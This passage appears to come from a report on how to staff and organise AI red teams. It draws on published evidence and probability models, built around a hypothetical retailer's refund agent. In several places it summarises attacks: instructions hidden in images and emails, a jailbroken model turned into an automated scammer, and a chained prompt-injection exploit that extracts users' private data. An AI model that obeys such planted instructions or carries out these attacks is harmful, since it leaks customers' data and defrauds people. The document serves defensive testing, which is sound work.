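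Public contests attract a wider range of people but rarely record their professions. In its summary of the large hijacking competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, CAISI gives no breakdown by occupation. It does report that attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker models too, but not the reverse. Comparing teams by counting their successful attacks can therefore be misleading, because one attack on a resistant model may be worth several on a weak one.

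According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its jailbreak filters. The application form asked whether applicants were new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist jailbreakers, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, and most of the recruits had prior experience. The question measured experience with jailbreaking rather than profession, so a lawyer and a penetration tester who both attack chatbots at weekends would give the same answer.

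Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the top performer on the company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. The platform's community grew to about 15,000 people, so one top performer is weak evidence about lawyers in general. But a company that hired only people with degrees in security or machine learning would have rejected this lawyer.

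Fredrikson also said the work has become more technical since contestants moved from chatbots to agents, because they now must configure test environments and plant hidden instructions on web pages or forums. He said fewer people are able and willing to do this. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. His company was relaunching its contest with beginner challenges and training certificates at the time, so he had a reason to encourage newcomers. If he's right, the retailer might find a talented attacker among its customer-service staff, but that person would need an engineer to set up the test.

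### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft has published the broadest account by a single team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. It describes five cases in detail and a sixth in passing, most of which didn't clearly need more than one profession.

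The server-side request forgery in the video application came from an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, and finding it was ordinary security work. Another model usually refused dangerous requests but often complied when the testers put the same kind of instructions on an image. Someone who regularly attacks models could have found that alone. A responsible-AI tester could have done most of the gender-bias test alone. In that test, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand.

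Building an automated scammer took a wider range of skills. The testers jailbroke a language model, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. A capable engineer could probably do all of this, although a fraud specialist might have made the scam more realistic.

Tests simulating users in distress most clearly needed several professions. Testers played people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or talked about harming themselves. Microsoft's team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. A penetration tester can easily play a bereaved person but may not know which replies would make one feel worse.

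The sixth case is a chained attack, like CAISI's. The testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The attack required skill in both prompt injection and software exploitation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether it took several people or one person who knew both.

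In the distress case, the outside experts mainly helped the team judge what it saw. The team also says it has called in experts on several operations to assess content that neither the testers nor a language model could evaluate, and it names medicine, cybersecurity and weapons as fields where this matters. Other evidence is consistent with this. In STAR, identity changed people's judgements but had no clear effect on their attacks, and CAISI's team had already found its two vulnerabilities when hijacking changed its opinion of them. The evidence isn't strong, but it suggests that a second profession may be more useful for assessing findings than for producing them. If so, the retailer could get part of the benefit at little cost by having a fraud specialist and a responsible-AI colleague read the raw findings every few days, although they couldn't assess flaws that nobody had looked for.

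Microsoft's paper has serious gaps as evidence on team composition. The company chose cases that illustrate its lessons, and it doesn't report how many flaws each operation found or who worked on it. A chart shows what share of operations tested for security and for responsible-AI harms each year, but not how much the team found.

Comparing the team's early and later years wouldn't show whether mixed teams find more, either. As the team broadened its work, the products also changed from fairly simple models to assistants that read documents and use tools, so either change could explain a wider range of findings. Even complete records would need careful interpretation, because Microsoft presumably assigns its broadest teams to its riskiest products, where there is more to find. It would still help if Microsoft published the hours, skills and findings for each operation, so that others could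 compare operations on similar products.

### How much each piece of evidence is worth

The grades in the table show how strong each item is as evidence on whether mixing professions helps a red team find more flaws. Good research can get a low grade because most of these researchers were studying something else. No item rates higher than "weak", so the next section covers software inspection and usability testing.

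| Evidence | What it compares | Main confounder | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, as told by OpenAI | Nothing, since it involved one mixed team | Unusual experience and early access, with no comparison group | Weak: a real product had a flaw that required two kinds of skill |
| Other ChatGPT Agent tests, as told by OpenAI | Several groups on versions of one product | Different tasks, hours, access and versions | Very weak: nobody can calculate the overlap |
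| Weidinger and colleagues, attackers | Members of a targeted group and outsiders | Identity varied, but profession didn't | None on profession, and inconclusive on identity |
| Weidinger and colleagues, annotators | Judgements by members and outsiders | No independent correct answer | Indirect: background can change how people judge a finding |
| Weidinger and colleagues, topics | Three red-teaming exercises and users' complaints | Different instructions and models | Very weak: several exercises can share a blind spot |
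| Feffer and colleagues' 2026 experiment | Instructions, with the same automated attacker | No human testers | None on skills, but a fair test must keep the instructions the same |
| *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* | Views of 22 computer scientists | Hardly any variation in profession | None |
| *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* | Nothing, since every team was mixed | No single-profession teams | None |
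| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Levels of jailbreaking experience | Experience isn't profession | None |
| Gray Swan's contests, as told by CAISI and Kahn | Individual contestants | People chose to enter, and their professions are mostly unknown | Very weak: a talented outsider can beat specialists |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing, since they describe selected cases | The company chose the cases, and its products and team changed together | Weak: some tests need several kinds of skill, but the yield is unknown |

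## Calculating what another kind of specialist would add

Without a direct comparison of AI red teams, the retailer has to use probability theory and experiments from other fields to estimate what another kind of specialist would add. Researchers in usability and software inspection have given many people the same material, recorded what each person found, and combined the lists to simulate teams of various sizes.

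### The detection formula

A tester's detection probability is the chance that this tester finds a given flaw in the time allowed. Call it pᵢ for tester i. The tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the team misses it only if everyone does, so the chance that the team finds it is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the testers. If two testers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the team finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%.

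Multiplying is correct only if the testers are independent, meaning that one tester's failure to find the flaw doesn't make another's failure more likely. Colleagues who took the same course and use the same tools tend to overlook the same things, so the formula overestimates what they find together.

The calculation also gives too high a result when someone enters an average over flaws that vary in difficulty. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding usability problems through heuristic evaluation*, asked people to criticise the transcript of a telephone banking call. The caller tries to move $1,000 between accounts, has to enter the amount in cents, and learns only at the end that the bank doesn't allow the transfer. The 31 computer science students in the study, who had no training in usability, each found an average of 22% of the transcript's 16 known usability problems.

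If each of five students finds 22% of the problems, the formula gives 71% for the group, but Nielsen's groups of five found only 51%. Some problems were easy to find and others very hard: 68% of the students noticed that the error message came too late, and none noticed that the system used both "enter" and "press" for the same action. Applying the formula to each problem separately and then averaging gives 49%, close to the measured 51%. The retailer should therefore estimate detection probabilities separately for each class of flaw. Nielsen assembled the groups at random from people who had worked alone, so the close match doesn't show that colleagues who work together find problems independently.

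### Whether different backgrounds find different flaws

Nielsen also tested 19 usability specialists and 14 people who specialised in both usability and telephone systems. The usability specialists found 41% of the problems on average, and the double specialists found 60%. A large part of the gap came from five problems that mattered more on a telephone than on a screen. For example, the spoken menu gave the digit to press before naming the option, so callers had to remember the digit while they waited to hear what it did. Only 11% of the usability specialists noticed this, compared with 71% of the double specialists. The two groups did about equally well on many of the other problems.

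This supports hiring people who know the particular kind of system, but it doesn't compare mixed teams with uniform ones. It may even support training one person in two fields, since two double specialists together found 81% of the problems on average, while three ordinary usability specialists found 74%. A penetration tester who has learned to attack language models might similarly be more useful to the retailer than two testers with one skill each.

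The best-known experiment on dividing up viewpoints comes from software inspection, in which people read a document to find defects. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) planted defects in specifications and gave them to professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each developer first read some specifications in the usual way. Two days later, after some training, each read others from an assigned perspective. Those given the tester's perspective wrote a test for every requirement, those given the designer's sketched a design, and those given the user's drafted a manual. Two graders marked the results without knowing which method each reader had used.

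In the main run in 1995, fourteen developers read specifications for a cash machine and a parking garage. The researchers simulated teams of three by combining individual developers' lists of defects. Teams that read in the usual way found 48.2% of the defects on average, and teams with one reader from each perspective found 62.4%. For specifications from NASA's field, flight dynamics, the figures were 79.3% and 85.3%. Both differences were statistically significant. In a smaller pilot in 1994, the gains were smaller and neither was significant at the 5% level.

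Mixing perspectives probably accounts for only part of this gain, because individuals also improved. On the cash machine and parking garage documents, the average reader's detection rate rose from 24.6% to 32.1%. With those averages in the detection formula, the predicted rate for a team of three rises from about 57% to 69% through better individual reading alone. Both predictions are too high, as Nielsen's students showed, but the increase of nearly 12 points is most of the measured 14. Everyone also used the assigned perspectives second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

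Basili and colleagues didn't compare mixed teams with teams whose three members all shared one perspective, but data from a partial repeat of their experiment make this comparison possible. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) gave the same two documents to 30 master's students, ten for each perspective. The perspectives didn't differ significantly in how many defects students found, how fast they found them, or which ones they found.

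They also published each student's results, so anyone can calculate what every possible team of three would have found. Mixing perspectives would have made almost no difference. For the parking garage, teams with one shared perspective and teams with three different perspectives would both have found an average of 14.3 of the 30 defects. For the cash machine, teams with one shared perspective would have found an average of 14.4 of the 29 defects, and mixed teams 14.9.

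The students had very little industrial experience, and telling people to think like testers doesn't give them a tester's knowledge. In the NASA experiment, however, developers with more years in a role did no better when they read from that role's perspective. The telephone specialists' knowledge clearly helped them. One possible explanation for all three results is that background matters much more for flaws that take particular knowledge to recognise than for those any careful reader could spot. Recognising hidden instructions in an email or unequal treatment of non-native English seems to take such knowledge, while noticing that an order search has returned a stranger's record may not.

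Different methods can find very different flaws, even when the people using them have similar training. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of testing OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Together, the methods found 1,033 vulnerabilities, only 30 of which were found by more than one method. Programs that scan source code found 823, but the researchers rated only 142 of these as more severe. People who explored the running system by hand found 185, including 165 of the more severe ones.

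The methods received very different amounts of work, since 62 students took part in the manual exploration. The study also compared methods rather than professions. Still, its results suggest that a team shouldn't expect broad coverage from three security testers using the same scanner, because one of them could find more with another method.

### What carries over to AI systems

Individual detection rates will probably be low for the refund agent too, so the retailer shouldn't expect one good tester to find most of its flaws. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which single evaluators found between 20% and 51% of the problems, on interfaces much simpler than a customer-service agent with access to payments. The exact percentages don't apply to the agent, because they depend on the flaws, the people and the time allowed.

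Nielsen's work also gives a reason to test the running agent as well as its design documents. Across six interfaces, evaluators had particular trouble noticing missing elements in paper versions. In running systems, missing elements were slightly easier to find than other problems, probably because people got stuck without them. A missing refund limit across accounts may not be obvious in a specification, but a tester who tries to collect a fourth refund will notice that nothing stops it.

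Unlike someone who reads a specification, a tester of the refund agent has to think of the right test and run it often enough for the flaw to appear. Suppose a flaw shows up in 2% of runs, and a tester has a 50% chance of thinking of the test. The tester's chance of finding the flaw is then about 9% with ten runs and about 48% with 150.

An ML researcher who writes a script for repeated runs could therefore raise a colleague's detection probability from 9% to 48% without thinking of any new tests. The inspection experiments couldn't have measured this kind of help, because the readers worked alone. The detection formula leaves it out too, unless someone raises the other testers' probabilities by hand.

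### Three of one profession or one of each

Suppose the refund agent has 30 flaws, of which 10 suit a security tester, 10 an ML researcher and 10 a responsible-AI specialist. Every tester has a 0.5 probability of finding each flaw in their own class and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the others. These numbers are invented, and all the flaws in a class are equally hard to find.

Three security testers together find each security flaw with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and each flaw of another kind with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A team with one tester from each profession finds each flaw, whatever its kind, with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59.5%. The table shows how many flaws each team can expect to find.

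| Team | Security flaws (10) | Model flaws (10) | Responsible-AI flaws (10) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three security testers | 8.75 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 14.2 |
| One of each | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 | 17.9 |

The same method gives the value of adding another person. For each flaw, that person adds their probability of finding it multiplied by the chance that everyone else misses it. If the retailer already has two security testers, they would find 11.3 flaws on average. A third security tester would add 2.9, and an ML researcher would add 5.1.

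The result depends on the mix of flaws. If a share s of them are security flaws and the rest belong to the other two classes, the three security testers find, on average, 0.875s + 0.271(1 − s) of all the flaws. This is more than the mixed team's 0.595 when s is above about 0.54, which could easily be true of an internal tool with a lot of ordinary software and few users who could be harmed.

The retailer can't know before testing what share of the flaws are security flaws. In this example, the mixed team can expect to find 17.9 flaws however they are distributed, while the security team can expect anywhere from 8.1, if none are security flaws, to 26.3, if all are. A retailer that doesn't know what is wrong with its agent may reasonably prefer the mixed team for this reason alone. Past incidents and earlier tests are some guide to the share, but if only security testers have looked, most of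 the known flaws will be security flaws.

Broader training reduces the mixed team's advantage. If each tester's chance of finding a flaw outside their own class rises from 0.1 to 0.3, three security testers would find 21.9 flaws on average and the mixed team 22.7. The retailer might then do better to choose the three most capable testers available, whatever their profession. The totals also count all flaws equally, so a team with a lower total could still find more of the flaws that could cost the retailer serious money or injure a customer.

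### Chained flaws and communication

Finding the chained flaw from the skill table in which an email makes the agent send other customers' addresses to an attacker takes two steps. The security step is to notice that the agent can search every customer's orders, and the model step is to find wording that makes it do so. The detection probabilities are the same as before, and finding one step doesn't change anyone's chance of finding the other.

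If the testers pool partial findings, the team needs only one person to find each step. The mixed team succeeds with probability 0.595 × 0.595, or about 35%. Three security testers are very likely to find the security step but much less likely to find the model step, so their chance is 0.875 × 0.271, or about 24%.

If the testers don't talk to one another, one of them has to find both steps alone. Each security tester has a 5% chance of doing so (0.5 × 0.1), so a team of three has about a 14% chance. In the mixed team, the security tester and the ML researcher each have a 5% chance and the responsible-AI specialist has a 1% chance, so the team has about an 11% chance. When everyone works separately, the mixed team is therefore slightly less likely to find this flaw than three security testers, but good communication more than triples its chance.

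These figures assume that whenever the team has found both steps, someone sees that they fit together. This may be harder for people from different professions, because each has to recognise the importance of something they wouldn't have looked for. If the three security testers always make the connection, the mixed team keeps its lead only if it does so in a little over half of the cases where two people each found one of the steps. CAISI's team made such a connection in its test of ChatGPT Agent.

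The inspection research gives less reason to expect gains from discussion. Regnell and colleagues reviewed nine earlier experiments, and three found that meetings to combine defect lists produced no net improvement. People found new defects in the meetings, but this gain was offset because the meetings left out defects that individuals had already found. A single reader could presumably have found most of those defects, so the meetings had few partial findings to combine. A mixed red team should gain more from sharing, but it can lose findings in the same way. It would be sensible to have everyone write down partial findings before any discussion, and to keep every item on the list until someone has tested it in combination with the others.

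### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. Software researchers use the overlap between reviewers' lists in the same way to estimate how many defects nobody has found. If one tester finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

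N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

Suppose one tester finds 18 flaws in the refund agent and another finds 12, with 6 on both lists. The first tester found half of the second tester's flaws. If the first tester also found half of all the flaws, there are 36 in total (18 × 12 / 6). Together they found 24 different flaws, so about 12 remain. This estimate is rough because only six flaws are shared, and the total could plausibly be as high as the upper forties even if the method's assumptions hold.

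The main assumption is again that the testers are independent. Specialists who look in different places will find few of the same flaws, which makes m small and the estimate too large. In the invented example with 30 flaws, a security tester and an ML researcher working alone would each expect to find 7, with about 1.1 in common. Putting these averages into the formula gives a total of about 45, which is far too high. Two security testers testing the same agent would also expect to find 7 each, but with about 2.7 in common, so the formula would give a total of about 18, which is far too low.

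The estimate can also be too low for a mixed pair if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, as Regnell and colleagues' data show. For each document, one can treat the five students with one perspective as the first tester and the five with another as the second. The six possible pairs give estimates of 23 to 27 defects, but the documents contained 29 and 30 known defects.

Ideally, the retailer should have two people from the same profession search the refund agent separately for one class of flaw, then estimate the number of flaws in that class alone. Even this will probably miss some difficult flaws. The estimate can be a reason to keep testing, but a low one doesn't show that the agent is safe, particularly if nobody on the team knew how to look for a certain kind of harm.

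### A comparison an organisation could run

A comparison of real teams would be too large for most companies. The predicted gap in the worked example is 3.7 flaws out of 30. If the results of similar teams have a standard deviation of about 4, a company would need about 20 teams of each kind, or 120 testers, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

A smaller version uses simulated teams. The retailer recruits three people from each profession, and each of the nine works alone for two days on a copy of the refund agent with 30 planted flaws, for a total of 18 person-days. The retailer can then combine their lists on paper into 27 mixed teams, with one person from each profession, and three single-profession teams. The 30 teams' results aren't independent, because the teams are all drawn from the same nine people.

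Basili and colleagues dealt with this overlap by reshuffling people between groups and recalculating the result each time. The retailer can do the same with professions. There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three. If the advantage of mixed teams under the real professions ranks among the 14 largest, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With detection probabilities as far apart as 0.5 and 0.1, nine people would probably be enough. In simulations of documents with 30 defects in three classes, Regnell and colleagues found that ten readers per perspective were enough to detect differences in probability above 0.3, though they used a different statistical test.

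The retailer can randomly assign copies of the agent and the order of tasks, but it can't randomly assign people's professions. If its ML researchers are more experienced than its penetration testers, the effects of experience and profession will be hard to separate. So it should choose people with similar seniority and be careful about applying the result to anyone else. A larger study that uses real teams should also randomly assign people from each profession to teams.

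The choice of planted flaws could decide the outcome. If a security engineer writes them all, more than 54% will probably be security flaws. People from all three professions should write them, in proportions that the retailer fixes in advance from its incident records and complaints. None of the writers should be testers. A few of the flaws should be chained. Testers will also find real flaws that nobody planted, and these should count. Nielsen added six of the 16 problems in his study to his own list only after reading what his evaluators had written.

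Besides the same brief, access and hours, everyone should get the same computing budget, and time spent writing scripts should count towards the hours. If real teams take part, they should divide up the work the same way. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of how people search software for vulnerabilities, found evidence that teams become more effective when they work breadth-first. A mixed team that happened to work this way could beat a security team that didn't, for reasons unrelated to its skills.

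At least two graders should grade each finding without knowing who reported it. Someone should first rewrite the reports in a standard form, since a phrase like "membership inference" would reveal the author's profession. The graders should rerun each attack a fixed number of times and follow written rules on what counts as a single flaw.

The way vulnerabilities are counted can change which method appears to find more. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) tested the same four methods and reported that automated attack tools found between 22 and 71 vulnerabilities an hour, while people exploring by hand found fewer than one. Elder and colleagues later got nearly the opposite ranking in their student experiment, with 0.55 an hour for automated attack tools and 2.22 for manual exploration. They suspect that the earlier researchers counted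 each alert from a tool as a vulnerability. In their own main test, such tools produced 787 correct alerts for only 23 vulnerabilities. A script that gets the refund agent to obey 200 versions of the same hidden instruction should likewise count as one find.

The single-person design can't measure what communication adds. On a third day, the nine testers could form three mixed teams and share their notes, while the graders count any chained flaws that weren't on anyone's list. The extra day alone might account for some of these. To estimate how many, a company with more testers could have other teams spend that day on the same agent without their members talking to each other.

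### Measuring each profession's contribution

The simplest way to measure a tester's contribution is to count their unique finds, meaning flaws the team would have missed without that person. The count should reflect severity, because a profession that finds a few dangerous flaws may be more valuable than one that finds dozens of small ones. The retailer might give 1 point for a nuisance, 5 for a loss of money and 25 for an injury or a large leak of customer data. A security tester with four unique 1-point finds would then score 4, and a responsible-AI specialist who alone found the swollen-battery advice would score 25.

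People who know the business should set these points before testing starts. Elder and colleagues lowered the severity of some vulnerabilities after discussions with the OpenMRS team. Error messages that revealed details of the source code didn't matter much, because the code was already public.

Counting only unique finds can undervalue people with similar skills. If two security testers both find the open log store, neither gets credit, yet the team could have missed it if both had been absent. A second score can divide each flaw's points equally among everyone who found it. For a chained flaw, the people who supplied the necessary steps share the points. The unique score helps the retailer decide whether it can do without one person, and the shared score shows more fairly who did the work.

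Neither score measures the help that specialists give one another. The retailer could separately record each time one tester's script exposed a flaw that another had suspected, and each time a specialist's assessment changed a finding's severity and the blind graders agreed with the change. It should also divide the points by hours worked, since an expert who joins for two afternoons will find less than one who works all week.

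A single test provides too little evidence to judge a profession. One serious flaw is worth 25 points in this scheme, and finding it within the week is partly luck. The retailer would do better to keep the same records over several tests before dropping a specialist who scored nothing in the first.

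## Choosing how to organise the specialists

Testing the refund agent requires all three professions, so the retailer has to decide who employs the specialists, who directs their work and who receives the results. It could hire a permanent mixed team. It could leave people in their existing teams and run joint operations, in which those teams test the same system under one plan. It could also have a core of one or two people borrow specialists from other departments for each test, or pay outside testers.

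Companies often combine these structures. The table compares them in their pure form, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Permanent mixed team | Joint operations | Small core that borrows | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | One head, outside the product team | Each team keeps its own head, with one lead per operation | Core lead reports to security or risk, and borrowed staff keep their managers | A contract with an executive outside the product team |
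| Cost | High and fixed | Low if the teams already exist | One or two salaries plus borrowed days | No fixed cost, but a high price per test |
| Speed | Can start within days | As slow as the busiest team | A few weeks' notice | Weeks for contracts and access |
| Independence | From the builders, but not from the employer | The same | Weak if the product team lends the specialists | High, unless the company controls the scope and access |
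| Typical failure | Everyone starts to look in the same places | Flaws fall between the teams | Departments don't release their people | Nobody inside owns the fixes |
| Suits | Many risky AI products with frequent releases | Large organisations with established teams | A few AI systems and some skilled staff | No suitable staff, or a need for rare expertise or an outside check |

### A permanent mixed team

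Microsoft's AI red team probably became interdisciplinary some time after it was founded. A Microsoft post dates the team to 2018 and calls it "a group of interdisciplinary experts", but Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (July 2024) says its founder, Siva Kumar, started in the traditional way, with cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around the company in studies of whether generative AI could harm people. The groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Sources disagree on the founding date. Siva Kumar's SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, also gives 2018, while CSO Online gives 2019.

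Later accounts list slightly different specialists. Siva Kumar's 2025 column mentions neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and CSO Online's June 2026 list includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Either the company changes its domain experts as its products change, or the accounts give different examples from the same staff.

The team is separate from the people who build the products. It reports problems to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how serious they are, and other groups then deal with them. Ray's article doesn't name the executive the red team reports to. One advantage is that testers don't grade their own discoveries. If a tester got the refund agent to issue one undeserved refund, a measurement team could send it a thousand similar emails and report how often they succeed. But a finding can easily be neglected when it passes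 between two teams, so one person should follow it until the fix is in place.

NVIDIA puts offensive-security professionals and data scientists in one team "under the banner of information security". The team looks for technical compromise, damage to the company's reputation, and breaches of rules that could lead to fines. A model with a broad effect on society would count as a reputational risk. This approach works well for the refund agent's open log store. But if the agent treats a customer unfairly, the team would count that only as a risk to the company, and the risk would look small if the customer never complained.

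NVIDIA's framework partly makes up for this. It includes harm and abuse as a phase of the assessment, and the company can assign any phase to whichever team has the skills. Technical testers are supposed to consider these harms during their own work, or lend their tools and expertise to an ethics team.

The company pays a permanent team's salaries whether or not there is anything to test. Microsoft has enough work for its team, since Bullwinkel and colleagues drew on more than 80 of its operations, but a retailer with one refund agent doesn't. The main benefit is speed, because permanent testers know the product, have accounts and tools, and can start soon after a developer changes something. They also learn how their colleagues think, which should help them combine flaws into a single attack, although after a few years they may all have the same blind spots.

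### Separate teams and joint operations

Microsoft's AI red team has a mix of specialists, but in June 2026 it was still in a separate organisation from the company's cyber red team, according to CSO Online. Pete Bryan, the AI red team's technical lead, said the two teams were working together more and more closely because agents combine the usual risks of software with those of AI. In his view, neither team can deal with both kinds of risk alone.

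Google instead has a dedicated AI red team that is "closely aligned with traditional red teams" but has its own AI experts, according to *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023). The team takes ideas for attacks from the company's threat-intelligence groups, which track real attackers, and from research at Google DeepMind. Daniel Fabian led Google's red teams in 2023 and still led red teaming when he shared the AI red team's lessons in *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), so the team probably belongs to the security organisation.

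Google also has a Content Adversarial Red Team. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* says the team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, images, audio, video and agents. That is about seven a week, so most of them were probably much smaller than a full simulation of an attacker. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page says another group, the internal Gemini team, constantly runs automated attacks on the model. Fabian and Crisp also expect the engineers who build a product to test its parts, with red teams supplementing that work.

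Microsoft separates AI systems from conventional software, while Google separates security from content, so the two arrangements probably risk missing different chains of flaws. If the retailer copied Google, the content team might report the bereavement story and the security team might report the missing refund limit separately. If it copied Microsoft, one team could find both, but the AI red team and the cyber red team might both miss the email that carries a database command into the order search.

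The best argument for joint operations is that some attacks on AI start with an ordinary break-in. In an example from Fabian and Crisp, an attacker sends a phishing email to an engineer at a rival company, uses that engineer's access to reach a colleague on the ML team, and copies the model. An attacker with the same access at the retailer's vendor could also alter the refund agent's model. A security tester would know how to get in, and an ML researcher would know what to change so that the agent paid certain customers but otherwise behaved normally.

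Fabian and Crisp advise companies to combine security and AI experts "when feasible". They report early signs that investing in AI expertise has been highly successful, because their exercises anticipated some attacks that criminals later used. They don't give figures or say what a security team without AI experts would have found.

Joint operations cost little extra if the teams already exist, but they are slow to arrange. If each team is free in half of all weeks and their schedules are unrelated, a team working alone can start in the second week on average. Two teams working together have to wait until the fourth week on average, and three until the eighth. Managers can avoid most of this delay by booking the teams at the same time as they set the release date.

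The teams also need a single lead and a shared list of findings, or the operation becomes two separate tests with two reports. NVIDIA's framework helps here too, because every phase feeds into the same assessment, whichever team carries it out.

### A small core that borrows specialists

Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and assembled a temporary group to examine it. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, which collects case studies from the industry body's member companies, describes a group of more than 20 specialists from law, policy, AI, engineering, research, security and responsible AI. They tested the model without any of Microsoft's safeguards and looked for as many kinds of failure as possible. They also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and then interviewed them.

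For Bing Chat, Microsoft's first product to use GPT-4, more than 50 specialists worked in weekly sprints. Each week they tested the most important features and risks and gave written results to the people responsible for measurement and fixes. They had a list of risks from the earlier round but still found new ones, though the case study doesn't give the number.

Microsoft's post describes the work on Bing Chat as "hundreds of hours" by dozens of experts. If 50 people shared at most 1,000 hours, each spent no more than 20 hours on average. Borrowing staff can therefore bring in varied knowledge for a few days of each person's time. But Microsoft had thousands of employees to choose from, and it is easier to persuade managers to lend them for a new flagship product.

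Borrowed specialists also need help with the attacks. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could help someone do biological harm. Anthropic taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring in its public products. A fraud analyst who joined the test of the refund agent would need someone to set up fake orders and explain how hidden instructions work. The core team exists largely to provide this help and to keep the tools and records between tests.

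Borrowing specialists is cheaper than hiring them if the retailer runs few enough tests. Suppose it already has a core tester and needs two more specialists for eight days each per test. Briefing adds a quarter to their time, making 20 borrowed days per test. Two permanent specialists would work about 440 days a year, so borrowing is cheaper below 22 tests a year (440 / 20). At four tests a year, the retailer would borrow 80 days.

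These invented figures leave out the main risk, that a department agrees to lend someone, then gets busy and sends whoever has the least to do, like the part-time interns on one of the red teams that Ren and colleagues described. The retailer should put the borrowed people's names and days in writing and have their managers sign. Borrowed staff should report findings to the core lead, who should report to someone outside the product team. Developers lent by the product team can explain how the agent works, but they shouldn't decide what the test covers.

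### Outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The Frontier Model Forum says there were 41, with expertise in fields such as fairness, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and later versions with new safeguards. OpenAI reduced the risk in many of the areas they tested, but some risks remained.

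The experts were independent of OpenAI's developers, but OpenAI chose the fields, based partly on problems in earlier models and partly on users' interests. Such a group is unlikely to find harms in fields the company left out. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI divided the work among several outside groups, and it has since added automated attackers.

Microsoft has also started looking outside the company for expertise. In July 2026, it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), an extension of its AI red team. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many of the most dangerous failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team has. This admission is notable because Microsoft's own red team speaks 17 languages, but it is an argument for the programme rather than a result from it.

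Part of the alliance gives unrestricted money to 18 university labs on six continents. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. The labs don't owe Microsoft any particular work in return, which protects their independence but also means the money doesn't pay for a test of any product. A retailer that gave a lab $25,000 on these terms might learn nothing about its refund agent.

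The other part of EXTRA is a network of outside specialists who can join red-team operations directly when Microsoft lacks knowledge of a language, culture or type of attack. Microsoft's permanent team still runs these operations.

Companies can also attract outsiders by paying for each flaw they find. Microsoft's *Securing AI and Cloud with the Zero Day Quest* (2024) announced a hacking contest with double rewards for AI flaws and direct access to the company's AI red team. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities*, the contest paid out $1.6 million, and Microsoft offered up to $5 million for the next one. Both figures combine AI and cloud flaws. A company pays nothing if nobody finds a flaw, but it can't know what the participants tried, so a contest that turns up no flaws is weak evidence that a product is safe.

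Companies can't hire all the expertise they need. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let American and British government institutes test their models before release. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that testing for national security risks had to involve governments because only they have the necessary expertise. But Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company and the American institute developing methods, datasets and workflows together. This may well improve the tests, but it also means that Microsoft helps design the tests used on its own models.

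The retailer would have to hire a company instead. Forrester gives $200,000 as the top price for a full assessment, which would pay for 200 working days of employees' time at an assumed $1,000 a day. Outsiders are worth the price if they have skills the retailer can't find, or if a regulator or business partner wouldn't trust an internal report. They are also free of the product team's deadlines. However, they depend on the retailer for access, scope and the next contract, and they don't know its business. An outsider may never ask about bereavement if nobody mentions the refund policy's exception for it. Someone at the retailer has to explain such things at the start and take responsibility for the fixes after the testers leave.

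### What official guidance asks for

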